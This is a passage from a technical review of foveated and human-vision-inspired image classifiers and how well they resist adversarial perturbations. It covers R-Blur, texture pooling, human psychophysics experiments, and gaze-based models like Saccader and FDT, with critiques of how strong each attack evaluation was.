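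### How strong was the attack?

R-Blur adds noise and chooses fixation points, and both could make an attack look weaker than it should. Shah and colleagues drew the noise once and used the same pattern for every test image, both during the attack and afterward. The attacker therefore knew the noise exactly and could compute exact gradients. Because the attacker faced no randomness, the benefit of noise probably comes from what the network learned by training on noisy images.

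Even after Zhang and colleagues switched off the randomness in the multi-resolution defense, its loss had a significant local minimum, where a gradient attack can get stuck.

Shah and colleagues ran four further checks on an ImageNet model:

- **More steps.** The attack's success leveled off at 50 steps, and 25 steps did nearly as well.
- **EOT.** Averaging ten gradients at each step left accuracy at about 19 percent, the same as without averaging. If the noise stayed fixed here as it did elsewhere, the ten gradients were identical and the result could not have changed. The check is informative only if they let the noise vary.
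- **A straight-through estimator.** Replacing R-Blur with the identity in the gradient calculation raised accuracy to 52 percent. The true gradients are therefore much more useful to the attacker than this substitute.
- **AutoAttack.** This suite includes a black-box attack. It reduced accuracy to 32, 16 and 2 percent at the three L-infinity budgets, at most 3 points below APGD.

The AutoAttack result is the most convincing of these. Shah and colleagues also argue that R-Blur can't hide its gradients because blurring and desaturation are differentiable and deterministic. But they leave out the noise, and a differentiable defense can still mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable front end that was unusually resistant to gradient attacks after being trained together with a frozen classifier, and attributes this to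 gradient masking. R-Blur is less likely to have the same problem because its front end is a fixed, untrained blur.

The handling of fixation points is a more serious gap in principle. As in their test of the warp, Shah and colleagues kept the points they had computed on the clean images. This helped the attacker, who knew exactly where the model would fixate, but the attacker couldn't move those points, whereas an attacker of a deployed model might be able to.

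The gap hardly changes the conclusion in practice, because five preset points scored 45 percent and the predicted ones 44. Dropping the gaze predictor therefore loses no measurable accuracy, makes the model almost four times as fast and gives the attacker no gaze to manipulate. This comparison used only ten classes, though, and predicted points might help more where objects are small or off-center. Shah and colleagues estimated the possible benefit by trying 49 points per image and counting the image as correct if any of them gave the right answer. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 percentage points, but this figure is optimistic because a real model wouldn't know which of its 49 answers to trust.

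No other group seems to have published its own attack on R-Blur. A useful attack would average gradients over many noise patterns to smooth the loss, then test the perturbed images on the model with its noise fixed.

### Later work on degraded images

Some later methods keep the fovea but process the periphery differently. *SAFER-AiD* (2025) samples the periphery sparsely, fills in the missing pixels using patterns learned from clean images, and moves the fovea to the most informative regions. The output can go to any classifier. The aim is to discard perturbed pixels, which works best against an attacker who doesn't know which pixels the model will keep, because one who does can concentrate the perturbation on them.

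Other studies drop the fovea and degrade the whole image, but only in training, which tests more directly whether experience with poor images produces the robustness. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on images processed to resemble human vision from birth to age 25. The images start out blurred, nearly colorless and low in contrast, and improve as training goes on. To imitate poor contrast vision, the program splits each image into patterns of different widths with a Fourier transform and deletes the faintest ones. All testing used ordinary sharp images.

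Accuracy under PGD rose from 11 to 39 percent at a budget of 0.001, which is a quarter of a gray level and half the smallest budget in the R-Blur tests. When Lu and colleagues trained networks with only one kind of degradation, contrast produced most of the gain, and blur and color mainly helped with blurry or compressed images. This result and the R-Blur results may have the same explanation. Noise hides faint patterns and the contrast step deletes them, so both may teach a network not to rely on faint detail, which is all that a small perturbation can change. Adversarially trained networks did well against white-box attacks in the same study, but took 4.6 times as long to train and were about half as accurate under heavy impulse noise.

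Blur alone helped much less against adversarial attacks. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that began heavily blurred and became sharp after a fifth of the training, with some blurred images mixed in until the end. Errors on corrupted images fell from 24.6 to 17.6 percent, but the success rate of PGD at 2/255 fell only from 54.3 to 50.4 percent. That gain is doubtful because the attack looks weak. It failed on nearly half of the images with an ordinary network, whereas APGD reduced the accuracy of the plain CIFAR-10 network in the R-Blur study to 0 percent at nearly the same budget.

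Raj and colleagues also combined the blurring with adversarial training, which nobody seems to have tried with R-Blur. Adding the blurring changed the attack's success rate from 21.0 to 21.4 percent and raised the error rate on clean images from 6.2 to 9.0 percent.

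## Texture pooling in peripheral vision, and evidence from human observers

Blurring the outer part of an image imitates the eye's loss of acuity, but acuity isn't the only limit on peripheral vision. A letter that is easy to read alone at the edge of vision becomes hard to read when other letters are close to it, an effect called crowding. By a rule of thumb called Bouma's law, objects interfere with each other when the spacing between them is less than about half their distance from the fixation point. A letter 10 degrees from the fixation point therefore needs about 5 degrees of clear space around it.

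According to *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, the dominant explanation of crowding is that the visual system pools features over a region. For example, it might keep the average orientation of the strokes in the region but lose track of which stroke belonged to which letter. Such averages are summary statistics, which describe a region as a whole. Researchers have linked crowding to different brain areas. *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* ties it to V4 and finds no such link for V1, V2 or V3, which come earlier in visual processing.

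### Different images that look the same

If the periphery keeps only summary statistics, two physically different images with the same statistics should look identical there. In 2011, Freeman and Simoncelli built a model to produce such images, called metamers. It covers an image with overlapping regions whose diameter is a fixed fraction, called the scale factor, of their eccentricity, and measures texture statistics in each region. A program generates new images that match those statistics. A larger scale factor discards more information and distorts the image more.

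Freeman and Simoncelli's observers couldn't tell two generated images apart at scale factors up to about 0.5, a value that matched Bouma's law and the growth of receptive fields in V2, the area after V1. But Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* that the observers compared generated images only with each other, never with the original photographs. Two generated images can be hard to tell apart without looking like the photograph, just as two patches of random noise can.

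Wallis and colleagues made the missing comparison. They showed people three images in succession, two of them identical, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The table gives the critical scale, the largest scale factor at which people couldn't tell the images apart. The texture-like photographs mostly contained material such as grass, gravel or fur, and the scene-like ones contained more faces, buildings and text.

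| Comparison | Texture-like photographs | Scene-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two generated images | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Original against generated image | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The value of 0.22 is an extrapolation, because people could still spot the generated scenes at 0.25, the smallest scale factor the program could produce. At 10 degrees from the center of gaze, a scale factor of 0.22 gives regions 2.2 degrees wide instead of 5. The periphery therefore keeps much more structure than the original result suggested, at least where a scene contains objects and long edges.

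Texture pooling might still weaken an attack, because it discards exact positions and a perturbation usually has to align with the image. Suppose a region contains many edge-filter responses, each either +10 or −10, and the model keeps only the average of their squares, which is 100. An attacker who can move each response by 1 does best by moving them all away from zero, which raises the average to 121. Moving them in random directions raises it only to 101. Pooling therefore protects well against a perturbation that isn't aligned with the image, but an attacker who can compute gradients through the pooling will align it.

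### Texture pooling inside a network

Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, put this kind of pooling inside a classifier. Their module replaces the network's internal representation with a texture-like version, generated separately in regions that mimic foveated receptive fields. They added it to VGG-11, an ordinary convolutional network, and trained ten copies from different random starting weights on 20 classes of scenes and 20 classes of objects. They then attacked the networks with PGD at several points during training.

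Gant and colleagues found that the module significantly improved robustness on scenes, especially when the loss on held-out images was at its lowest during training. The improvement on objects was not statistically significant. This may be because recognizing a forest or a beach depends more on texture, while recognizing an object depends more on its outline, but that is a guess. They found no tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness.

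The gain on scenes doesn't prove that foveation helped. The module distorts the network's internal values during training, and training with any distortion may teach a network to ignore small changes, as the noise in R-Blur seems to. Gant and colleagues ran controls that distorted the internal representation in directions unrelated to texture. These controls help show whether texture matters, but not whether foveation does. Foveation could be tested with a module that pools over regions of equal size everywhere, since any gain that remained couldn't come from foveation. Generating texture usually starts from random noise, so the attack may also need EOT.

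*Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (Deza and Konkle, 2020) had used similar controls to test other abilities. It compared foveated texture with foveated blur and uniform blur, all keeping the same amount of information. The texture version was more accurate on new images and when parts of the image were hidden, and it stayed more sensitive to fine detail. The paper left adversarial robustness as an open question. Sensitivity to fine detail might even make the texture version more vulnerable to attack.

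### What robust networks have in common with the periphery

Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, started with a network that adversarial training had made resistant to attacks and asked whether it represented images as human peripheral vision does.

They started with a photograph x and an image of random noise, then adjusted the noise until the network responded to it as it did to the photograph:

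$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \|g(x) - g(x')\|_2$$

Here g is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The resulting image shows what information the network keeps, since everything it ignores can take any value. Harrington and Deza did this for about 900 photographs, with both an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network produced recognizable pictures with texture-like distortions, while the ordinary network produced pictures that look nothing like the originals to a person.

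For comparison, the researchers used a model related to Freeman and Simoncelli's to make "texforms," images that keep the coarse layout and local texture. Twelve people did two tasks while looking at a fixed point. In one, they saw three images in the periphery for 100 milliseconds each and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the center of gaze and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it.

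People could almost always tell the ordinary network's images from the photographs, at every eccentricity. For the robust network's images, performance declined as eccentricity increased and was close to chance a little beyond 30 degrees. Performance on the texforms followed a very similar curve. Harrington and Deza concluded that adversarially trained networks capture some aspect of peripheral processing that ordinary networks miss.

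Part of the match between the two curves comes from the design. Harrington and Deza chose the texform settings so that, by a measure of image similarity, the texforms would differ from the photographs about as much as the robust images did. Almost any moderate distortion also becomes harder to see farther from the fixation point. The ordinary network's images can't show whether texture is special, because they differ so obviously from the photographs. Images with a different but equally visible distortion would be a stricter control.

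The experiment compares representations and doesn't test a defense. The robust network had no fovea and got its robustness from adversarial training. Even if robust networks discard the same information as the periphery, discarding it does not necessarily make a network robust. Gant and colleagues tested more directly whether it does, with mixed results.

Harrington and Deza also propose how people could become robust without adversarial training. As people look around, they see the same object sometimes with the fovea and sometimes with the periphery, and learn to treat the sharp and scrambled versions alike. This experience would give them some of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Shah and colleagues' hypothesis is similar, but involves blur instead of scrambled texture.

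### Adversarial images shown to people for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people resist adversarial examples by using images designed to fool ten networks at once. They put a simulated retina in front of the networks, which blurred each part of the image according to its distance from the center of gaze. The attack's gradients passed through this layer, so the perturbation used only detail that a viewer could in principle see.

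The 38 participants looked at a cross, saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then saw a series of random patterns that cut short further processing. They chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed each pixel by up to 32 gray levels, eight times the limit in the common ImageNet benchmark, and were visible. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. The table gives the number of participants who were less accurate on the adversarial images. Some took part in more than one session.

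| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalyzed the same experiment. The adversarial images raised people's error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. This effect was much smaller than the effect on two networks that the attack hadn't used, which the same kind of images fooled 57 to 89 percent of the time.

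Another condition showed that the perturbation did more than make the images harder to see. Participants saw, for example, an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and had to answer cat or dog. They chose the attacker's label more often than chance in all three groups. The bias was significant only in quick answers.

### Does more time undo the effect?

Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with no time limit generally saw the right class. They suggested that feedback between brain areas, which takes time, may make people more robust. Alternatively, they suggested, people may still be vulnerable to other perturbations that attacks on networks without feedback fail to find.

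Eye movements could also explain the recovery. A 63-millisecond display is much shorter than a normal fixation, so participants saw each image while looking at a single point. With more time, they could move the fovea to other parts of the image, but they could also gather more evidence from the same point or use feedback processing. Isolating the effect of eye movements would require comparing equally long displays with the gaze held still and with free eye movements.

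Later results make the recovery look less complete. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 percent with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9 percent with the flipped one, a gap of 4.6 points that is within the range for brief displays. The researchers caution that such a large perturbation may have hidden useful parts of the animal.

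To avoid that problem, they ran three larger experiments online, each with nearly 400 people and perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 gray levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked. In the experiment with two wrong classes, both might show an omelet, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck," and participants chose which looked more like a cat. Across the three experiments, participants chose the image the networks favored about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the budgets. Even at 2 gray levels, they agreed with the attack 52 percent of the time in the experiment with two wrong classes, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that the attack hadn't used.

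These experiments measure a slight preference when the picture itself favors neither answer. When participants named the object in a single perturbed image, they made few errors even with perturbations of 16 gray levels. With more time, the real object therefore seems to dominate the decision, though the perturbation still has a small influence.

Agreement between people and networks also depends on the design of the experiment. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give a fooling image, even for some images that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Participants seemed to make educated guesses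 from features such as color. The experiments with matched pairs are less open to this objection, because both images come from the same picture and the perturbations are small.

### Does uneven sampling protect people?

The simplest version of the premise, that the retina filters out the perturbation before the brain can use it, explains little in these experiments, although fine patterns in the periphery can be lost this way. The briefly shown images were 256 pixels wide and covered 14.2 degrees, or about 18 pixels per degree. Ashraf and colleagues measured a resolution limit of about 41 pixels per degree at 10 degrees from the center of gaze, roughly where the corners of the image lay. By that measure, the eye could resolve the pixels everywhere in the picture, although a faint perturbation is harder to see than a test pattern. A picture that takes up less of the visual field lies closer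 to the fovea and loses less detail.

The simulated retina also made less difference than Elsayed and colleagues expected. They had tried the attack with and without it on one cat picture, and the version without it looked less like a dog. In the later study, Veerabadran and colleagues found that the layer wasn't essential and detected no reliably strong increase in the attack's effect on people when it was included. If the eye's uneven sampling were a major obstacle to an attack, accounting for it should have helped more. However, the online participants could move their eyes, so a layer that assumes a single fixation point only roughly modeled what they saw.

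Luo and colleagues suggested that foveation might protect people from adversarial examples because they look at salient objects and the low resolution of the periphery suppresses the background. Their results limit this idea, since the part of a perturbation on the object did nearly as much damage to a network as the whole perturbation. A person looking straight at the object sees the most harmful part in the sharpest detail.

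The idea that peripheral vision trains the brain to rely on robust features is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require the retina to remove the perturbation at the moment of viewing. People could therefore resist a perturbation that falls entirely on the fovea. Harrington and Deza's results are compatible with this idea, but none of these human experiments varied people's experience of peripheral vision.

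Other differences between people and classifiers could produce the same resistance. Veerabadran and colleagues list richer training data, the many tasks that vision serves, knowledge of objects and three-dimensional structure, and feedback connections. They cite networks that became more robust when researchers added such features. Their list doesn't include retinal sampling, although they mention it elsewhere as a difference between human and machine vision.

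## Moving the gaze: sequences of glances and the choice of fixation

People choose each new fixation point partly from what they have already seen. Several classifiers copy this by taking a series of glances at an image, and some of their designers argue that a moving gaze makes a network harder to attack. It could help because the attacker doesn't know which points the model will fixate, or because one perturbation can't fool the model at every glance. Many of the published tests don't separate these two effects.

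### Ways to choose a fixation point

The fixation policy determines what a white-box attacker needs to know.

| Policy | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preset points | Reddy and colleagues' five points | The list of points |
| Random points | Guo and colleagues' random crops | The distribution of points, and enough samples from it |
| Predicted human gaze | Luo and colleagues' saliency crops, R-Blur | The gaze predictor as well as the classifier |
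| Learned policy that takes the highest-scoring point | FoAViS | The policy network, and a substitute gradient for the choice |
| Learned policy that draws a point at random | RAM-LPM | The policy network, and many draws from it |

Designers usually use reinforcement learning to train the policy that chooses fixations, because picking one position from a list has no useful gradient. Killick, Henderson and colleagues avoid this problem in *Foveation in the Era of Deep Learning* with a model that is differentiable end to end. But an attacker can use the same gradients to move the gaze, as with *Polar Transformer Networks*.

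If a learned policy always picks the highest-scoring point, an attacker with the weights can compute every fixation in advance. The fixations are uncertain only if the model draws them at random, and even then the attacker can sample from the same distribution.

### Uncertainty and averaging

Some models average the logits from all their glances, while others feed each glance into a recurrent network and classify the image from the network's final state. A recurrent model takes more computation to attack because the attacker has to compute gradients through the whole sequence, but standard software computes these gradients automatically.

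In an invented example of when averaging helps, a model takes four glances at separate parts of an image, and the correct label leads by 3 in each. With the full perturbation budget, an attacker can cut the lead in any one glance by 6.

| Attack | Lead in each glance | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one glance | −3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 |
| L2 attack on all four | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| L-infinity attack on all four | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3 |

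An L2 attacker has to divide the budget among the four glances. An even split gives each glance half the norm, which cuts each lead by 3 instead of 6. The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so an L-infinity attacker can attack all four glances at full strength. Averaging over separate parts of an image therefore gives no protection against an L-infinity attacker who knows which parts the model will use. Picking one of the four glances at random doesn't help, because all four give the wrong answer.

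Averaging over several glances, like averaging over random fixation points, protects a model only when the glances share pixels and the attacker would have to change those pixels in opposite ways to fool the model at each glance. Uncertainty about where the model will look adds protection only if the attacker prepares for fewer fixation points than the model might use.

### A learned gaze with no other defense

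A classifier with hard attention uses only selected patches of an image. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) describes one for ImageNet that uses square patches 77 pixels wide from a 224-pixel image. One network computes class logits for 361 overlapping patches, spaced 8 pixels apart. Another network, which takes the whole image as input, scores the positions. At each of six glimpses, the model selects the highest-scoring position it hasn't yet used. It then averages the logits from the six patches.

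Elsayed and colleagues attacked the model on 3,906 images at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, using PGD with up to 300 steps and the gradient-free SPSA attack with up to 819,200 model runs per image.

| Model | Clean | SPSA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| DRAM, an older recurrent model with glimpses | 66.6% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| BagNet, the type of classifier inside Saccader, without a gaze | 72.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
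| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At least one attack reduced every model's accuracy to below 1 percent. PGD fooled Saccader almost every time, even though it used only the classifier's gradient and ignored the network that chooses fixation positions. An attack that succeeds without the gaze gradient is enough to show that a model is vulnerable, so the omission matters only for models that survive the attack.

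Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a fixation choice with no gradient doesn't make a model robust and may even hinder adversarial training, which needs good attack gradients at every step. Kiritani and Ono later attacked RAM-LPM with the same budget, and it kept 6.2 percent accuracy under PGD at the same image size. RAM-LPM differs from Saccader in both its random gaze and its log-polar samples, so either could account for the small gain.

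*FoveaTer* (Jonnalagadda, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added fixations to a transformer. This type of network represents an image as a set of vectors, called tokens, and computes attention weights that control how much each token draws on the others. In FoveaTer, six convolutional layers first produce a 14 by 14 grid of vectors. The model then keeps the 3 by 3 block at the fixation point and averages the others over larger areas, reducing 196 vectors to 22.

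The model next fixates on the position with the most attention, giving less weight to attention from earlier glances and excluding positions the fovea has already covered. It keeps the sharp vectors from earlier glances, so five fixations use 22, 31, 40, 49 and 58 vectors. The total of 200 is close to the 196 of a single full view, so training takes about the same amount of computation.

The coarse periphery contributed more to accuracy than the memory of earlier glances. Removing the periphery reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.3 to 62.9 percent, removing the sharp vectors reduced it to 72.6, and discarding only those from earlier glances reduced it to 75.3. Every glance therefore depends heavily on averages that cover most of the image, and an attacker who shifts those averages affects all the glances.

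Jonnalagadda and colleagues report that FoveaTer withstood PGD better than the same kind of transformer without pooling. The comparison isolates the effect of pooling and fixations well, but the measured gain is reliable only if the attack was strong. As with FoAViS, the attacker would need BPDA to get a useful gradient for the choice of fixation.

### Whether a longer look undoes an attack

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, compared three ways of sampling an image within the same recurrent model. In this model, one network takes a low-resolution view of the whole image and draws the next fixation point at random from a map of likely positions, avoiding places near earlier points. Another network processes the samples taken at that point, and a recurrent network accumulates the results.

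The samplers were a single crop, a pair of crops with different widths and resolutions, and a retinal sampler that blurs the periphery and then warps the image. By the paper's warp formula, neighboring samples are about 0.8 pixels apart at the fixation point and 12 pixels apart at the edge. For comparison, Choi and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and a recurrent model that redistributes its attention without moving a fovea. They used 100 ImageNet classes and no adversarial training. The table shows how often an untargeted attack succeeded at four L-infinity perturbation limits.

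| Model | Clean accuracy | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | 75.6% | 28.7% | 43.1% | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Two crops | 81.2% | 51.0% | 71.5% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| One crop | 75.1% | 64.4% | 82.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Recurrent attention, whole image | 83.1% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary network | 81.8% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The retinal model makes more mistakes on clean images, which could make its attack success rates look better than they are. If the rates count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy at 0.003 was about 43 percent, compared with about 23 percent for the two-crop model and about 2.5 percent for the ordinary network. The retinal model is therefore still more robust after this correction, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the perturbation budget grows, and even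 a budget of 0.007 is less than two gray levels.

The recurrent model without a fovea was no better than the ordinary network, so recurrence alone evidently doesn't provide the protection. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2020) reported state-of-the-art robustness for this design in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, but probably because they combined it with adversarial training.

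This was a much more thorough attack than most foveated models have faced. Choi and colleagues computed gradients through the sampling and added random noise to the fixation points. They ran 100 steps of PGD and averaged 40 gradients at each step, for a total of 4,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 25 in Reddy and colleagues' test of random fixation. Running more steps changed little. PGD was far more effective than SPSA, and it succeeded every time at a budget of 0.02. Choi and colleagues don't say whether the gradients also passed through the network that chooses the fixation points.

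The claim that the model recovers from an attack is weaker. The attacker optimized the perturbation for twelve glances, but the model took twenty-four. The success rate of a targeted attack against the retinal model kept falling during the extra glances, while against the other models it stayed level or rose. Choi and colleagues suggested that the model may correct itself when it has more time. But an attacker who knew that the model would take twenty-four glances could optimize for all of them.

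The first twelve glances are better evidence, because the attack covered them and its success rate against the retinal model still fell from glance to glance. This fits the idea that fooling the model at different glances requires conflicting changes to the image.

Another experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests where the conflict comes from. They made a perturbation for one fixation point, then ran each model from about a thousand points on the same image. The perturbation fooled the retinal model only in a small area around the original point, but fooled the cropping models over a larger area. Moving a crop only shifts the pattern, which a convolutional network handles the same way wherever it appears, whereas moving the center of a warp changes the size and shape of everything in the image. When the attacker added a fixation point in the corner, the vulnerable area around the original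 point shrank in the retinal model but not in the others. Choi and colleagues show this on example images and don't measure how common it is.

### Attacks made on other networks

Some researchers tested moving gazes only with transferred attacks, which use perturbations computed on a substitute network, called a surrogate. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, did this with two existing classifiers:

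- **GFNet** shrinks the image to 96 by 96 pixels for a quick look, then takes three patches of that size from the full-resolution image. A recurrent network chooses the patches and another combines the results.
- **FALcon** starts from a grid of preset points and expands a box from each one that seems to lie on an object. It passes the most confident box to an ordinary ResNet-50.

The attacks had ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With perturbations that PGD computed on a DenseNet-121, the plain ResNet-50 kept 30.9 percent accuracy, FALcon 43.2 percent, GFNet 55.6 percent and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 47.6 percent. GFNet scored higher on this test than the adversarially trained network, but the latter would also resist a direct attack, which the test didn't include.

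Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the gains to processing small images and to looking from several points. To test shrinking alone, they shrank perturbed images made on a ResNet-34 and gave them to the plain ResNet-50, which had no gaze and had never trained on small images. Its accuracy rose from 31.5 percent at full size to 54.1 percent at 128 by 128 pixels, close to the 55.5 percent of a GFNet built for that size. On clean images of that size, GFNet scored 76.7 percent and the ResNet-50 scored 64.4 percent, so the ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its clean accuracy on the perturbed images.

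When the attacker shrank the images before computing the perturbation, GFNet's accuracy at 128 pixels fell to 36.2 percent. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which matches the networks inside GFNet, it fell to 12.1 percent. Neither attack used GFNet itself or its policy.

The gains also depended on the surrogate. On 1,000 images perturbed using a vision transformer as the surrogate, FALcon scored 21.0 percent and GFNet 35.0, compared with 32.0 for the plain ResNet-50. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the study as measuring robustness without any tailored defense, and they call for specialized white-box attacks on these models.

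*SAFER-AiD* divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 patches of 56 by 56. In each of three glances, it reads one patch in full and a random 6 percent of the pixels elsewhere. Together, the glances cover about a third of all pixels, and a recurrent network reconstructs the rest.

The model picks the first patch at random. A policy trained by reinforcement learning picks the others and never repeats a patch. The reward is the classifier's confidence when its answer is right, and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong.

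The main tests used transferred attacks with a budget of 16/255 on 2,000 images that the undefended classifiers classified correctly. The attacks included TGR, which was designed to transfer between transformers, and MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum. The table averages the published results over four surrogates.

| Attack | No defense | Random glances | Learned glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 17.2% | 28.7% | 32.9% |
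| MI-FGSM | 28.6% | 36.3% | 40.0% |

The full system gained 13.3 to 21.6 points under TGR and 9.6 to 12.9 under MI-FGSM, depending on the surrogate. Random glances produced most of this gain, so it comes mainly from sparse sampling and reconstruction. Learning where to look added about 4 points.

The gradient-free test of SAFER-AiD used SPSA at budgets up to 16/255. At the largest budget, the defense raised average accuracy from 32.7 to 47.9 percent. But undefended networks shouldn't still reach 32.7 percent at that budget. Elsayed and colleagues' SPSA attack reduced an ordinary ResNet to 0.1 percent at an eighth of it, so the attack on SAFER-AiD was probably much too weak to show how well the defense would work against a strong one.

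The paper also reports a white-box test with APGD. Because the policy has no gradient, the researchers replaced it with five hand-picked fixation points for this test. With a ResNet-50, the defense kept 51.3, 47.7 and 36.5 percent accuracy at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 gray levels, compared with 49.6, 42.4 and 30.8 percent for a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training.

If these numbers held up, a front end that never trained on attacked images would beat adversarial training. One reason for doubt is that accuracy at 1 gray level was only 23.3 percent with a ResNet-18 behind the same front end, far below the other classifier's accuracy, though both are ordinary networks with no defense of their own. The front end also draws a new random set of peripheral pixels at every glance, and the paper doesn't report attacks that average gradients over those draws.

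With the learned policy, accuracy rose by about 2 to 5 points, but the attack computed no gradients through the policy. The paper says that the system's lack of gradients "inherently defends against gradient-based adversarial attacks," which nearly describes gradient masking. It also acknowledges that this test can't fairly measure what the policy contributes.

### Choosing patches inside a transformer

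*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), which makes several fixations within one pass instead of taking a sequence of glances. In each block of the network, a small layer selects which image patches to process and which to pass on unchanged. A setting called the fixation budget controls roughly what share of the patches the network processes.

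Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to the eye is loose. Every patch gets the same mixture of fine and coarse features, regardless of its distance from a fixation point. The selected patches can also be anywhere in the image and can change from block to block.

They compared FDT with DeiT, the standard transformer it builds on, using 100 ImageNet classes and twelve attacks. At a fixation budget of 0.5, they report that average accuracy under attack rises from 26.3 to 33.3 percent, a relative gain of 27 percent. That average includes a test with ordinary random noise, which the table leaves out. The table's third column divides average accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which removes the advantage of a model that is better at the task. The last three columns all use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

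| Model | Clean | Average of 12 attacks | Share of clean accuracy kept | MI-FGSM, 10 steps | APGD, 10 steps | FFGSM, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 80.9% | 22.3% | 28% | 0.9% | 8.9% | 21.9% |
| FDT, fixation budget 0.2 | 75.4% | 44.0% | 58% | 16.6% | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| FDT, 0.3 | 80.0% | 37.3% | 47% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 27.6% |
| FDT, 0.5 | 81.9% | 29.7% | 36% | 3.1% | 15.2% | 24.9% |
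| FDT, 0.7 | 83.1% | 27.9% | 34% | 2.1% | 10.8% | 28.1% |
| FDT, 1.0 | 84.5% | 28.5% | 34% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 34.7% |

Higher clean accuracy explains little of FDT's gain over DeiT. At a fixation budget of 0.5, it accounts for about 0.3 points of the 7.4-point gain in the average. At a budget of 0.2, FDT is less accurate than DeiT on clean images but still scores twice as high under attack.

The average is a poor measure of robustness, though, because an attacker would use the strongest attack. At 8/255, MI-FGSM lowered every model's accuracy the most. It left FDT with 3.1 percent accuracy at a fixation budget of 0.5 and 16.6 percent at 0.2. Counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack would lower these figures further.

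The way the gain depends on the fixation budget is also suspicious. FDT does slightly worse than DeiT under APGD when it processes every patch, and its gain grows as it skips more patches. Choosing which patches to skip is the one step with no useful gradient, so this choice may make the network harder to fool, or it may only make the gradients less useful to the attack.

The last two columns support the second explanation. APGD's ten steps should do more damage than FFGSM's single step. They do against DeiT, but the single step does more against FDT at fixation budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, so the attack fails the step check for gradient masking. Some attacks were also weak for other reasons. For example, the PGD attack had a budget of 0.1, or about 25 gray levels, but its five steps of 2 gray levels could cover less than half of that.

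A better attack would be easy to build. Akkaya and colleagues trained FDT with Gumbel-Softmax, which supplies a smooth gradient for the yes-or-no choice, but turned it off during the attacks to test the network as it would run in practice. An attacker could use the smooth version for BPDA.

### What each attack included

The table shows how researchers attacked each system. FoveaTer's row describes what an attack on its design would involve.

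| System and test | Gradients through the sampling | Averaging over random fixations | Attack on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader, PGD | Yes, through the classifier | Not needed, since the gaze isn't random | No |
| Saccader, SPSA | No gradients used | Not needed | Only indirectly |
| FoveaTer | Possible, since the pooling is differentiable | Not needed once the starting point is fixed | Needs a substitute gradient |
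| Choi and colleagues, PGD | Yes | Yes, 40 draws per step | Not reported |
| GFNet and FALcon, transferred attacks | No | No | No |
| SAFER-AiD, transferred attacks | No | No | No |
| SAFER-AiD, SPSA | No gradients used | Not reported | Only indirectly |
| SAFER-AiD, APGD with preset points | Yes | Not reported for the random pixels | No, the test removed the policy |
| FDT, twelve attacks | Yes, through the selected patches | Not needed, since the choice isn't random | No |

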